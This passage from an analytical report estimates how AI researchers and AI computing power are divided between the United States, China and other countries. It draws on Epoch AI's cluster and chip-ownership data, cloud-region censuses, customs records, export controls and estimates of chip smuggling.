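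Another approach is to follow the staff of a single laboratory. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) studied the 223 people credited on five papers that DeepSeek published between January 2024 and February 2025. They took each person's past and present institutions from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and found usable histories for 201 of them.

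Of the 201 researchers, 111 had only ever been at Chinese institutions. Forty-nine had been at an American institution at some point, 31 of them for just one year. In the latest data, 171 were in China and 15 in the United States.

The last figure is suspicious. The American institutions of these supposed DeepSeek authors include Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka. OpenAlex has to group papers by author, and many Chinese researchers have the same name in the Latin alphabet. It probably merged some of DeepSeek's engineers with doctors and scientists of the same name. Such errors add foreign institutions to the careers of people who never left China. The true share of authors trained entirely in China is therefore probably higher than 55 per cent, and the share with American experience lower than 24 per cent.

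Johnston and Zegart's 2026 update, *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, found 80 authors with an American affiliation. Of all the authors who had moved between countries, 70.3 per cent ended up in China. In their first study, Johnston and Zegart concluded that the United States trains such researchers but doesn't retain them.

The two studies chose their people differently, which explains why this result seems to contradict Sheehan and Zhuang's finding that only 10 per cent of their group had gone to Chinese institutions. Sheehan and Zhuang started with researchers in the United States and looked at where they went, whereas Zegart and Johnston started with people who had worked on a Chinese company's models, most of whom would naturally be in China. If 1,000 Chinese researchers moved to the United States and 100 later returned, the rate of return would be 10 per cent. But if a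 Chinese laboratory hired 30 of the returnees, a study of its staff could find that everyone with American experience had come back.

The DeepSeek studies show that a laboratory near the frontier can find most of its staff within China, but they can't measure how well the United States retains researchers. The DeepSeek researchers they cover are also much closer to frontier development than the average person in Zeki's or LinkedIn's data. No comparable study follows the staff of all the leading American and Chinese laboratories over time, which would be needed to measure how the people who build frontier models move between the two countries.

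## Mapping the machines: GPU clusters, cloud regions and data centres

AI chips are easier to assign to a country than researchers are, because they rarely move once a company has installed them and a large data centre is hard to hide. Epoch AI's database of GPU clusters is the main public record of where they are. As of May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the database and China had 15 per cent.

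### How Epoch AI finds the clusters

*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Konstantin Pilz and three colleagues, describes the database. The database includes a system if its chips can train large AI models, it stands on a single campus, and it had at least 1 per cent of the performance of the world's leading system when it started up. In March 2025, that threshold was about 2,000 H100-equivalents.

To find such systems, the researchers ran automated Google searches for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" for every 12-day period since January 2019. They also searched country by country for each year. They used a language model to extract names and chip counts from the more than 20,000 resulting web pages, which produced about 2,500 possible systems to check by hand. More systems came from Top500, a ranking of the fastest supercomputers, and from Epoch AI's own model database. Two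 Chinese-speaking analysts searched for systems in China and Hong Kong.

Epoch AI usually calculates a system's performance by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's advertised maximum speed. If the owner has announced only how much electricity the site will use, Epoch AI estimates performance from that. Each entry also gives the system's location, its owner and a rating of how certain its existence is.

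The national shares are based on 470 of the database's 825 entries. Pilz and colleagues left out 113 planned systems, 92 possible duplicates, 99 systems that were too small or otherwise outside the definition, 36 that may be spread over several sites and 15 that were too uncertain.

### National shares since 2019

At the start of 2019, the United States had about 70 per cent of recorded AI supercomputer performance and China about 20 per cent. China's share grew to about 40 per cent by the start of 2022 and then fell to about 15 per cent by March 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* cautions that the Chinese peak may be an artefact of low coverage.

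Economists at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, later totalled the database by month for a note on trade, *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (de Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026). They used a copy of the database from December 2025. The shares below come from the numbers behind the note's chart, in the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data*.

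| Date | United States | China | European Union | Rest of world | Two-country share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 38% | 37% | 8% | 17% | 75% |
| December 2022 | 49% | 30% | 11% | 11% | 78% |
| December 2023 | 66% | 14% | 6% | 13% | 80% |
| December 2024 | 62% | 23% | 3% | 11% | 85% |
| July 2025 | 69% | 18% | 4% | 10% | 86% |

Concentration grew on both measures. The HHI rose from 0.33–0.35 in December 2022 to 0.50–0.51 in July 2025, depending on how one treats the two groups of countries. The effective number of countries therefore fell from about three to about two.

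The month chosen for the 2022 baseline matters a lot. The American share of recorded capacity was 38 per cent in January. In May it jumped from 46 to 58 per cent as American capacity rose by two-thirds, probably in large part because the government supercomputer Frontier started up in Tennessee. By December the share had fallen to 49 per cent as new systems appeared in China and Europe.

The size of the American lead also depends on the unit. Chips calculate faster when they use less precise numbers, and newer chips can use 8-bit numbers where many older ones need 16 bits. The national shares are based on 16-bit speed, and on that basis the United States had 4.8 times China's capacity in March 2025. Pilz and colleagues calculate H100-equivalents from each chip's speed in the least precise format it supports. The United States had 850,000 H100-equivalents and China 110,000, a ratio of 7.7.

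Ownership changed even more than location. Companies owned less than 40 per cent of the recorded performance in 2019 and about 80 per cent in March 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 to about 15 per cent. Governments usually publish more about their machines than companies do, so the true shift may be larger.

This shift helps to explain the American lead. Many countries can afford a scientific supercomputer, and the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan used to rank high because they had built some. Few countries have companies that can pay for a system like xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which had 200,000 chips in March 2025. Its hardware was worth an estimated $7 billion, compared with about $600 million for each of the most expensive government machines.

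### What the database misses

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that the database covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. Coverage varies by chip and by company. The database includes 20 to 37 per cent of all Nvidia H100s produced by the end of 2024, but less than 4 per cent of Google's own chips and almost none of the chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. It includes 43 per cent of Meta's H100s, about 5 per cent of Google's and none of Apple's. It also includes 3 per cent of a comparable group of ByteDance's Nvidia chips.

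Low coverage biases countries' shares only when coverage differs between countries, because a country's true capacity is its recorded capacity divided by its coverage. If the database recorded exactly 15 per cent of every country's capacity, the shares would be correct.

Suppose the database records 20 per cent of American capacity but only 10 per cent of Chinese capacity. If it records 75 units in the United States and 15 in China, the true capacities would be 75/0.20 = 375 and 15/0.10 = 150. The United States would then have 2.5 times China's capacity, half the recorded ratio of five. The table also includes the rest of the world, with 10 recorded units and an assumed coverage of 15 per cent.

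| Coverage of US and Chinese capacity | True US share | True Chinese share | Rest of world | Two-country share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% and 15% | 75% | 15% | 10% | 90% |
| 20% and 10% | 63% | 25% | 11% | 89% |
| 10% and 20% | 84% | 8% | 7% | 93% |

The combined US and Chinese share hardly changes, because an error that raises one country's share mostly lowers the other's. But the American lead over China ranges from 2.5 to 10 times. The database is therefore much better evidence of the two countries' dominance than of the size of the gap between them.

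There is no strong evidence that coverage of China is this much worse. Pilz and colleagues compared their Chinese total with an estimate of China's computing capacity from the market research firm IDC and found coverage of 10 per cent for 2023 and 20 per cent for 2024, a range similar to their estimate for the United States. Recorded Chinese performance therefore grew 3.5-fold in a year when IDC's estimate grew only 1.7-fold, so part of the rise in China's share during 2024 may come from better searching.

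The Federal Reserve's total for China at the end of 2024 is 2.4 times the total in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* and 48 per cent of IDC's estimate. The Federal Reserve probably included possible duplicates and uncertain systems that Pilz and colleagues had removed, since it describes its figures as the sum of all systems in Epoch AI's database. If Epoch AI had instead found that many more Chinese systems, the database would now cover China far better than the United States, and the American share would be too low.

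Pilz and colleagues withhold their search method and any details that would identify Chinese systems, because Chinese web pages cited in earlier public reports had been removed or replaced with malware. Epoch AI also seems to round the Chinese entries. Since November 2020, the Chinese total in the Federal Reserve data has moved only in steps of a tenth of a unit, while the American total moves in hundredths. Rounding makes single entries less exact, but the errors should mostly cancel out in the national total. The secrecy is a bigger problem, because nobody outside the project can check for missing or duplicate systems.

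### Adding machines that don't exist yet

*The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking by the data centre company TRG Datacenters, puts the United Arab Emirates second and China seventh. It uses the same Epoch AI database, but counts planned clusters as well as existing ones. The second column of numbers below shows totals for the largest planned clusters in Epoch AI's table.

| Country | Total in TRG's ranking (million H100-equivalents) | Largest planned clusters (million H100-equivalents) |
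|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.7 | 36.6 |
| United Arab Emirates | 23.1 | 22.5 |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| South Korea | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| France | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| India | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| China | 0.4 | – |

Almost all the computing power credited to the top six countries is planned rather than built. China ranks below India because outsiders know little about its planned clusters, so its total consists mostly of machines that already exist. TRG's own figures for the United Arab Emirates should have raised doubts, since 188,000 chips and 23.1 million H100-equivalents would make each chip as powerful as 123 H100s. The planned campuses have an estimated computing power but no chip count, so they add only to the H100-equivalent total.

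Nearly all of the Emirati total comes from two entries in Abu Dhabi. One is a five-gigawatt campus planned for 2030, with 20 million H100-equivalents, and the other is a one-gigawatt project planned for 2029, with 2.5 million. Epoch AI describes the smaller project as part of the same campus, so adding the two probably counts some of the capacity twice. The United Arab Emirates can't be second by existing capacity, because in July 2025 China had 359 units in the Federal Reserve's data, while all countries outside the United States, China and the European Union together had 197.

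Planned clusters can show where companies and governments intend to build. De Soyres and colleagues find that the United States expects to keep its lead, with notable expansions in Asia and the Middle East. They leave out China for lack of information and warn that the figures are not a forecast.

Excluding China, the United States had 83 per cent of existing capacity in July 2025. Under the plans, its share would rise to 87 per cent at the end of 2026, then fall to 85 per cent at the end of 2027 and 54 per cent in 2030. The European Union would have 3 per cent in 2030 and the rest of the world 43 per cent.

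The fall after 2027 depends on very few projects, identified here by matching the yearly increases to entries in Epoch AI's table. The large Abu Dhabi campus accounts for 92 per cent of the rest of the world's increase in 2030. Four sites in France account for all of Europe's increase in 2028. Most of the American increase after 2027 comes from a single Meta campus that Epoch AI rates "unlikely" and lists on the basis of rumours.

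| Planned clusters included | US share in 2030, without China |
|---|---|
| All | 54% |
| All except Meta's rumoured campus | 37% |
| All except the large Abu Dhabi campus | 73% |
| All except these two | 58% |

Even if companies build everything on time, the amount of computing power is uncertain. For most of the largest projects, Epoch AI derives it from the planned electricity supply and the completion date, and calls the result a very rough estimate. The estimates for three projects planned for 2030 differ widely in H100-equivalents per megawatt: about 2,300 for Meta's site in Louisiana, 3,000 for a Saudi project and 4,000 for the large Abu Dhabi campus. At Louisiana's rate, the Abu Dhabi campus would have about 11 million H100-equivalents instead of 20 million.

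Planned campuses can also be hard to assign to one country. Epoch AI lists American companies and the Emirati company G42 among the future users of the Abu Dhabi campus. Counting by location assigns the whole campus to the United Arab Emirates, while counting by user would assign much of it to the United States.

### Counting buildings

The United States has 5,427 data centres and China has 449, according to Stanford HAI, citing the data centre directory Cloudscene. Germany (529) and the United Kingdom (523) also rank above China. Stanford HAI warns that the counts don't reflect size, computing capacity or use, but in its chapter summary it presents the American figure as evidence that the United States leads in "AI data centers".

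Cloudscene's count covers data centres in general, including those that host websites or company records and have no AI chips. It also doesn't account for size, which matters even more. The European clusters that Pilz and colleagues found have a combined 50,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus alone has four times as many, but could count as one data centre, the same as a small server hall in Frankfurt. The ratio of 12 American data centres to each Chinese one is therefore a very poor measure of AI capacity. It isn't even clear whether it overstates or understates the American lead, since China may have fewer but larger sites.

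Measuring capacity in megawatts accounts for differences in size between data centres. The World Bank finds that high-income countries had 77 per cent of the world's co-location capacity in June 2025, upper-middle-income countries (including China) 18 per cent, and low-income countries less than 0.1 per cent. Co-location centres rent space to other companies, so this measure leaves out the sites that Google or Meta build for themselves. It also doesn't separate AI from other computing.

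### Where customers can rent AI chips

Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute asked in which countries customers can rent AI chips from a large cloud company. Public information can answer this question more fully, because these companies tell customers which chips they offer in each "cloud region", a group of connected data centres near a particular city.

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) lists every cloud region of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent as of October 2023 and records which of five types of Nvidia chip each region offered, based on the companies' websites and customer interfaces. It then sorts countries by the best chips available there. "Compute North" countries have chips suited to training models, "Compute South" countries have only older chips better suited to running finished models, and "Compute Desert" countries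 have none.

The 2025 repeat of the census added three European companies. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) puts the nine companies' share of the world market at about 70 per cent. The 2025 results below come from ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The 2023 training figure counts places with A100 or H100 chips.

| | October 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud regions | 187 | 225 |
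| Regions with AI chips | 101 | 132 |
| – in the United States | 22 | 26 |
| – in China | 27 | 22 |
| Countries with AI chips | 30 | 33 |
| Countries with chips suited to training | 17 | 24 |

Most countries still have no cloud region with AI chips. In South America only Brazil has one, and in Africa only South Africa does. But among the countries that have them, these regions are spread much more evenly than computing power. The full country list for 2023 gives an HHI of 0.13, the same as for 7.6 countries with equal shares. The combined share of the United States and China fell from 49 per cent of regions with AI chips in 2023 to 36 per cent in 2025, while their share of recorded cluster performance grew.

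These results don't contradict each other, because the census measures access to chips, not the number of chips. A region counts once whether it has a few dozen chips or a hundred thousand. In 2023, China had more regions with AI chips than the United States, but most of them relied on the V100, a chip from 2017, and none had the H100, which was available in eight American regions. Cloud companies treat the number of chips in each region as highly confidential. None of the ten experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed would or could give figures, though they generally agreed that American regions probably had more chips of any given type.

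The census also leaves out private clusters such as Colossus, and the 2023 edition excluded Google's own AI chips. A country could therefore host one of the world's largest clusters without appearing in the census. It could also gain a cloud region and be no closer to training a frontier model.

The two editions are only roughly comparable. The additional European companies can explain some of the new regions, but not why China lost five. Chinese cloud companies are unlikely to have reduced their AI services during a boom, so the counting rules or the list of chips probably changed.

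Assigning the regions to the cloud companies' home countries raises the combined share of the United States and China from 36 to 95 per cent. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* reports that American companies run 87 of the 132 regions with AI chips, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. At least 61 of the American companies' regions must be abroad. A customer in São Paulo can rent AI chips in Brazil, where Brazilian law applies, but an American or Chinese company decides how many to install there.

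The OECD has since automated the method. OECD's *AI compute* describes software that queries cloud companies' systems for the chips offered in each "availability zone", a subdivision of a region, and rates the zone by its best chip. This makes frequent updates possible, but the OECD still can't tell how many chips there are. It also doesn't yet cover Huawei, which the Oxford census does. Because a region can contain several zones, comparing the OECD's zone counts with Oxford's region counts would show growth where none had taken place.

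## Who owns AI chips and where they end up

A database of individual clusters misses those whose owners don't disclose them. Epoch AI's other approach starts from the few companies that sell AI chips, so it covers almost all of the world's AI computing power. But sales figures don't show where the chips went, so Epoch AI divides the total by owner, destination and user. At the end of 2025, American companies owned about 80 per cent of the total. Customs data suggest that 72 per cent of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

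### From revenue to chips

Nvidia has sold about two-thirds of the total. Epoch AI estimates how many chips that is from the AI computing revenue Nvidia reports every quarter. It splits this revenue among the different chips, using Nvidia's comments to investors, and divides each part by an average price from press and analyst reports. For the H100, it assumes a price of $27,000 to $35,000 in 2023, falling to $22,000 to $30,000 in 2025.

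Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next one, Blackwell, not counting sales to China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million, so its errors are modest and partly cancel out in the total.

Chip counts are harder to estimate for other companies. Google buys its own chips through the chip designer Broadcom, so Epoch AI has to estimate both Google's spending and the price per chip. Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, but Amazon then announced that it had 1.4 million. So when a company discloses nothing, an estimate can be wrong by almost a factor of two.

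Epoch AI estimates the Chinese company Huawei's chip count by combining analysts' figures, which differ widely. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000 chips for 2025, while the US Commerce Department put the number at 200,000, perhaps because it counted only chips made entirely in China. Epoch AI settled on 800,000, equivalent to 530,000 H100s.

The total for all companies reached about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Chips from designers that Epoch AI leaves out probably account for less than 10 per cent of the world's stock.

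H100-equivalents don't account for memory or the connections between chips, both of which can matter a lot. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity as usually measured grew 2.6-fold.

### Five American owners

Nvidia tells investors that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from the largest cloud companies. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide this half among them, and checks the results against each company's total investment. It assigns Google's and Amazon's own chips to those two companies. It assigns all of Huawei's chips, and the chips Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, to Chinese customers.

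| Owner | Share of the world's AI computing power, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Google | about 25% |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | about 46% |
| CoreWeave, an American cloud company | about 4% |
| xAI | about 3% |
| Chinese companies | just over 5% |
| Others | about 17% |

The five hyperscalers in the first two rows owned 71 per cent at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies together owned less than any one of the five, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) notes that their share has fallen over time.

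The companies named in the table are all American, and their shares add up to 78 per cent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts American cloud providers' share at about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents, or 80 per cent. Some of the "others" are American too, but many aren't. Nvidia made 15 per cent of its 2025 data-centre revenue from "sovereign AI", its name for projects meant to give other countries their own computing capacity. It says the customers for these projects are mainly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom.

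When chips are counted by their owner's country, the two-country share is at least 83 per cent. The HHI is at least 0.61, equivalent to at most 1.6 equal-sized countries. There is no comparable figure for 2022, because Epoch AI's data on owners are weak before 2023.

### Following the chips through customs

American hyperscalers often build data centres abroad, as Epoch AI points out, so counting chips by owner doesn't show which country the chips are in. To work out where they are, Epoch AI uses customs records from around the world and estimates of China's own chip production.

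Customs records are useful here because nearly every AI chip must cross a border to reach a data centre outside Taiwan. Stanford HAI reports that the chips behind almost all AI computing power come from a single foundry in Taiwan. Nearly all advanced AI chips are also packaged there, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026), from the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒. Chips that China makes for itself don't cross a border, so Epoch AI has to add them separately.

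The United States has received 72 per cent of all AI computing power since 2022, China about 10 per cent and other countries the remaining 18 per cent. The two-country share is therefore 82 per cent and the HHI is 0.53 to 0.56, equivalent to 1.8 to 1.9 countries with equal shares.

The American share is rising. In the first half of 2026 it was 78 per cent, 商傳媒 reports. If the 72 per cent includes those six months, the share up to the end of 2025 must have been lower. At recent growth rates, chipmakers sold about 13 million H100-equivalents in the first half of 2026, on top of the earlier 20 million. The earlier American share, s, then follows from:

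(20 × s + 13 × 0.78) / 33 = 0.72

This gives about 68 per cent. American companies owned at least 78 per cent at that time, so roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing power belonged to American companies but was in other countries.

China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 per cent of the computing power, so the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. 商傳媒 attributes this to China's reliance on weaker chip models and to export controls.

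### Who uses the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic, the best-known developers, own very few chips and rent nearly all the chips they use from cloud companies. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis cluster that belongs to its competitor xAI.

Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips OpenAI uses from the power capacity of its data centres, which OpenAI has disclosed as 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI rents the same mix of chips as Nvidia sells, and calculates how many of them this power could run. It estimates 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services gives 1.64 million.

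That was 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI chips, by Epoch AI's estimate of May 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent. The total is probably still under half if the laboratories inside Google and Meta are included. The estimates for Google and Meta are especially uncertain because both companies also use many chips to choose which advertisements and posts people see.

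These figures can't be converted into national shares because Epoch AI tracks chip use only for these five developers, all American-owned. But they show that most AI chips don't train frontier models. More than half are used by other customers or for other purposes, such as recommendation systems, image generation and smaller developers' models. Even the five developers need many of their chips to answer users' requests.

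A single training run is small compared with what the world's stock of AI chips can do, as a rough calculation shows. Training Grok-3 took about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 can perform almost 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, and training uses perhaps 40 per cent of that capacity. If the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running at the end of 2025 could work as one machine, they could train Grok-3 in about 20 hours. Developers also run many experiments before the final training run, but a country's share of the world's chips is still a better guide to how widely it can use AI than to whether it can train a frontier model.

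### The export controls

The United States restricts the chips that companies can sell to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes how the rules developed:

- In October 2022, the Commerce Department imposed controls on all advanced chips with certain characteristics. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 that complied with the rules.
- In October 2023, the department tightened the controls, which ended sales of both versions. Nvidia then designed the much weaker H20 and started selling it in February 2024.
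- In April 2025, the department required a licence for the H20 as well. It lifted this restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip itself.

Export controls have made computing power more expensive for Chinese buyers. They spent almost $18 billion on H20s and got the equivalent of about 220,000 H100s, or roughly $80,000 per H100-equivalent. An H100 cost about a third of that. This comparison somewhat understates the H20's value, because its large memory makes it better at serving users than its speed suggests.

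The American government has since approved exports of the H200, a stronger chip, though no shipments had begun by January 2026. The main obstacle now seems to be the Chinese government. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November. China had let some H200s in, and several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, but the government had not approved large-scale imports. The chips in Hong Kong have more computing power than all the chips China officially bought from Nvidia between 2022 and 2025, which Epoch AI estimates at 400,000 H100-equivalents.

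### How many chips smugglers brought in

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI combines two estimates, one from each end of the smuggling route.

Epoch AI estimated how many chips have been diverted from the legal supply chain by collecting allegations from indictments and news reports, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up about nine-tenths of this total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

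Epoch AI reduces the total to account for allegations that may be false or overstated, then increases it to account for undetected smuggling. The result depends heavily on the detection rate. Suppose that 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China. If journalists and the authorities detect 80 per cent of all smuggling, the true total is about 190,000. If they detect 10 per cent, it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI considers rates from 10 to 80 per cent plausible and uses a median of 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

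The other estimate is based on resale inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Reporters have found dozens of vendors, some of whom sell a few chips at a time and others thousands. Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Near the middle of both ranges, 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000. The estimated total is higher because a few very large vendors can sell more than all the rest combined, and because some buyers arrange their own imports. For 2024 and 2025 together, this method gives 700,000 H100-equivalents.

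The two results are close, but they aren't independent. Several smuggling cases appear in both sets of evidence, and resale estimates depend on many of the same journalists. Epoch AI averages random draws from the two distributions, which narrows the interval as if their errors were largely unrelated, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. The averaging also pushes up the median. Epoch AI gives the diversion estimate more weight, so a weighted average of the two medians would be below 615,000.

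| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank | 103,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

All figures in the table are H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed part of its resale method from CNAS, so the three estimates are related. Epoch AI's estimate is the highest mainly because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved newer chips.

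Some other figures are given in chips or gigawatts rather than H100-equivalents. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025. This fits Epoch AI's count of 466,000 chips, many of which are more powerful than an H100. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If those chips had as much computing power per gigawatt as OpenAI's, they would amount to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. This is near the top of Epoch AI's interval, but *No Red Flags* was written in December 2026, so its figure may include a further year of smuggling.

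### Why estimates of China's share differ

Published figures for China's share range from 5 to 15 per cent. Epoch AI's report on smuggling makes it possible to connect them.

It equates 660,000 H100-equivalents with roughly 3 per cent of the world's stock, which implies a stock of about 22 million, slightly more than the usual 20 million. It also describes the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents in known cases as a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which implies a legal and domestic total of about 1.2 million, or 5.5 per cent of 22 million. Separate estimates add up to nearly the same total, about 1.15 million: 400,000 from Nvidia, 710,000 from Huawei and about 35,000 from Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer.

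Including smuggled chips, the total is about 1.9 million, or 8.5 per cent. The share could be anywhere from 7 to 13 per cent because of uncertainty in the smuggling estimate alone.

| What is counted | China's share |
|---|---|
| Legal purchases and Chinese production | 5.5% |
| The same plus smuggled chips | 8.5% (7 to 13%) |
| Customs records and Chinese production | about 10% |
| All chips that China can use, including rented ones (ChinaTalk) | about 12.5% |
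| Recorded GPU clusters, early 2025 | 15% |

The gap between 8.5 and 10 per cent is about 340,000 H100-equivalents. More smuggling could explain all of it, since the smuggled total would still be only 1 million, well within the interval. The sales data also leave out Huawei's output before 2024 and chips from smaller Chinese designers. If the customs data count Hong Kong as part of China, the H200s waiting there could add between 1 and 2 percentage points. Rounding could also account for some of the gap, because the higher figure is given only as "about 10 per cent".

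The customs figure probably includes some of the smuggled chips. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smugglers apparently hid the shipments from Malaysian customs but not from Chinese officials, who had no reason to stop them. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate. If other smuggled chips appear in neither country's records, China's true share could be higher than 10 per cent.

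Most of the remaining gap between 10 per cent and the 15 per cent in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* arises because the cluster shares use 16-bit speed, which favours China. Converting the American and Chinese figures to H100-equivalents, while leaving the small remainder for other countries unchanged, reduces China's share to about 10 per cent. This close agreement with the customs data may be partly luck, because the database misses many clusters. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese cluster totals as lower bounds for this reason.

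The evidence best supports an estimate of 8 to 10 per cent for China's share of AI chips, counting all those physically in the country. The widely quoted figure of 5 per cent is too low because it excludes smuggled chips, though it is a fair estimate of what China has obtained without smuggling.

### China's share since 2022

Epoch AI's estimates also allow a rough yearly series for China. The world's stock of AI chips tripled during 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, and additions that year were 2.7 times those of 2024. The world totals below follow from these figures. The table assumes, based on analysts' revenue estimates, that two-thirds of the H20s Nvidia sold to China arrived in 2024.

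| Period | World (million H100-equivalents) | China, legal and domestic | China, including smuggled chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | 1.7 | 0.18 (10%) | – |
| 2024 | 4.9 | 0.33 (7%) | 0.49 (10%) |
| 2025 | 13.3 | 0.63 (5%) | 1.11 (8%) |

The figure for 2022 and 2023 includes only Nvidia's chips, so the true share was above 10 per cent. Before US export controls began in October 2022, Chinese customers probably bought 10 to 20 per cent of Nvidia's A100s.

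China's computing power has grown quickly, but its share of the world total has shrunk. China added almost twice as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, or more than twice as much counting smuggled chips, but the rest of the world grew faster. Smuggling offset a large part of China's loss of share. The American share rose over the same period, so computing power in these data became more concentrated in one country, rather than in two.

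### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can also use chips that never enter China. American export rules generally allow them to rent computing power in other countries, unless the customer is on a sanctions list or the use is prohibited. Epoch AI names ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as one of Oracle's AI cloud customers.

Renting gives Chinese developers a legal way to train models on Nvidia's newest chips. It also lets them avoid relying on chips made in China. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that these chips tend to have many defects and are spread across many developers, which makes large training runs difficult.

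Cloud providers don't publish how much computing capacity Chinese companies rent, so the total is unknown. Even less is known about how much of it those companies use for training rather than for serving customers outside China. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* adds that providers don't seem to share the rental total with the American government either.

If ByteDance trains a model on Oracle's chips in Malaysia, the chips count as American in ownership data and Malaysian in customs data. Only a count by user would assign them to China, and Epoch AI's count doesn't yet cover any Chinese developer.

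ChinaTalk tries to include rented chips and concludes that China has access to about an eighth of the world's computing power. An eighth of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents is 2.5 million, about 640,000 more than the 1.9 million that seem to be in China. If ChinaTalk otherwise agrees with Epoch AI, Chinese companies rent about as much computing power abroad as smugglers have brought into China. That is plausible, since it would be only 4 per cent of what American cloud providers own, but a figure two or three times higher would be hard to rule out.

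### Huawei's output and the Horinger data centre

Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of new AI computing power in 2025, at least by advertised speed, largely because Nvidia's official sales stopped. Huawei's output also grew, from 180,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 530,000 in 2025, but some of that growth relied on foreign parts. Until the United States tightened the relevant controls, Huawei used imported memory and processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

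Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without access to foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028. If Nvidia still accounts for about two-thirds of the world's sales, Huawei's chips will make up less than 3 per cent of the computing power added in 2026, down from about 4 per cent in 2025.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In total, China has enough chips for very large training runs. At the end of 2025 it had 1.9 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than OpenAI used at the time. But China's chips are divided among many companies, while OpenAI can decide how to use its whole supply.

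Other American chips are widening the gap further. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s, more than China had accumulated from all sources by the end of 2025. Unless Chinese production grows much faster than Epoch AI expects, China's share will depend mostly on imports, and so on whether both governments let through chips like the H200s in Hong Kong.

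## Following the money: venture capital trackers and what they leave out

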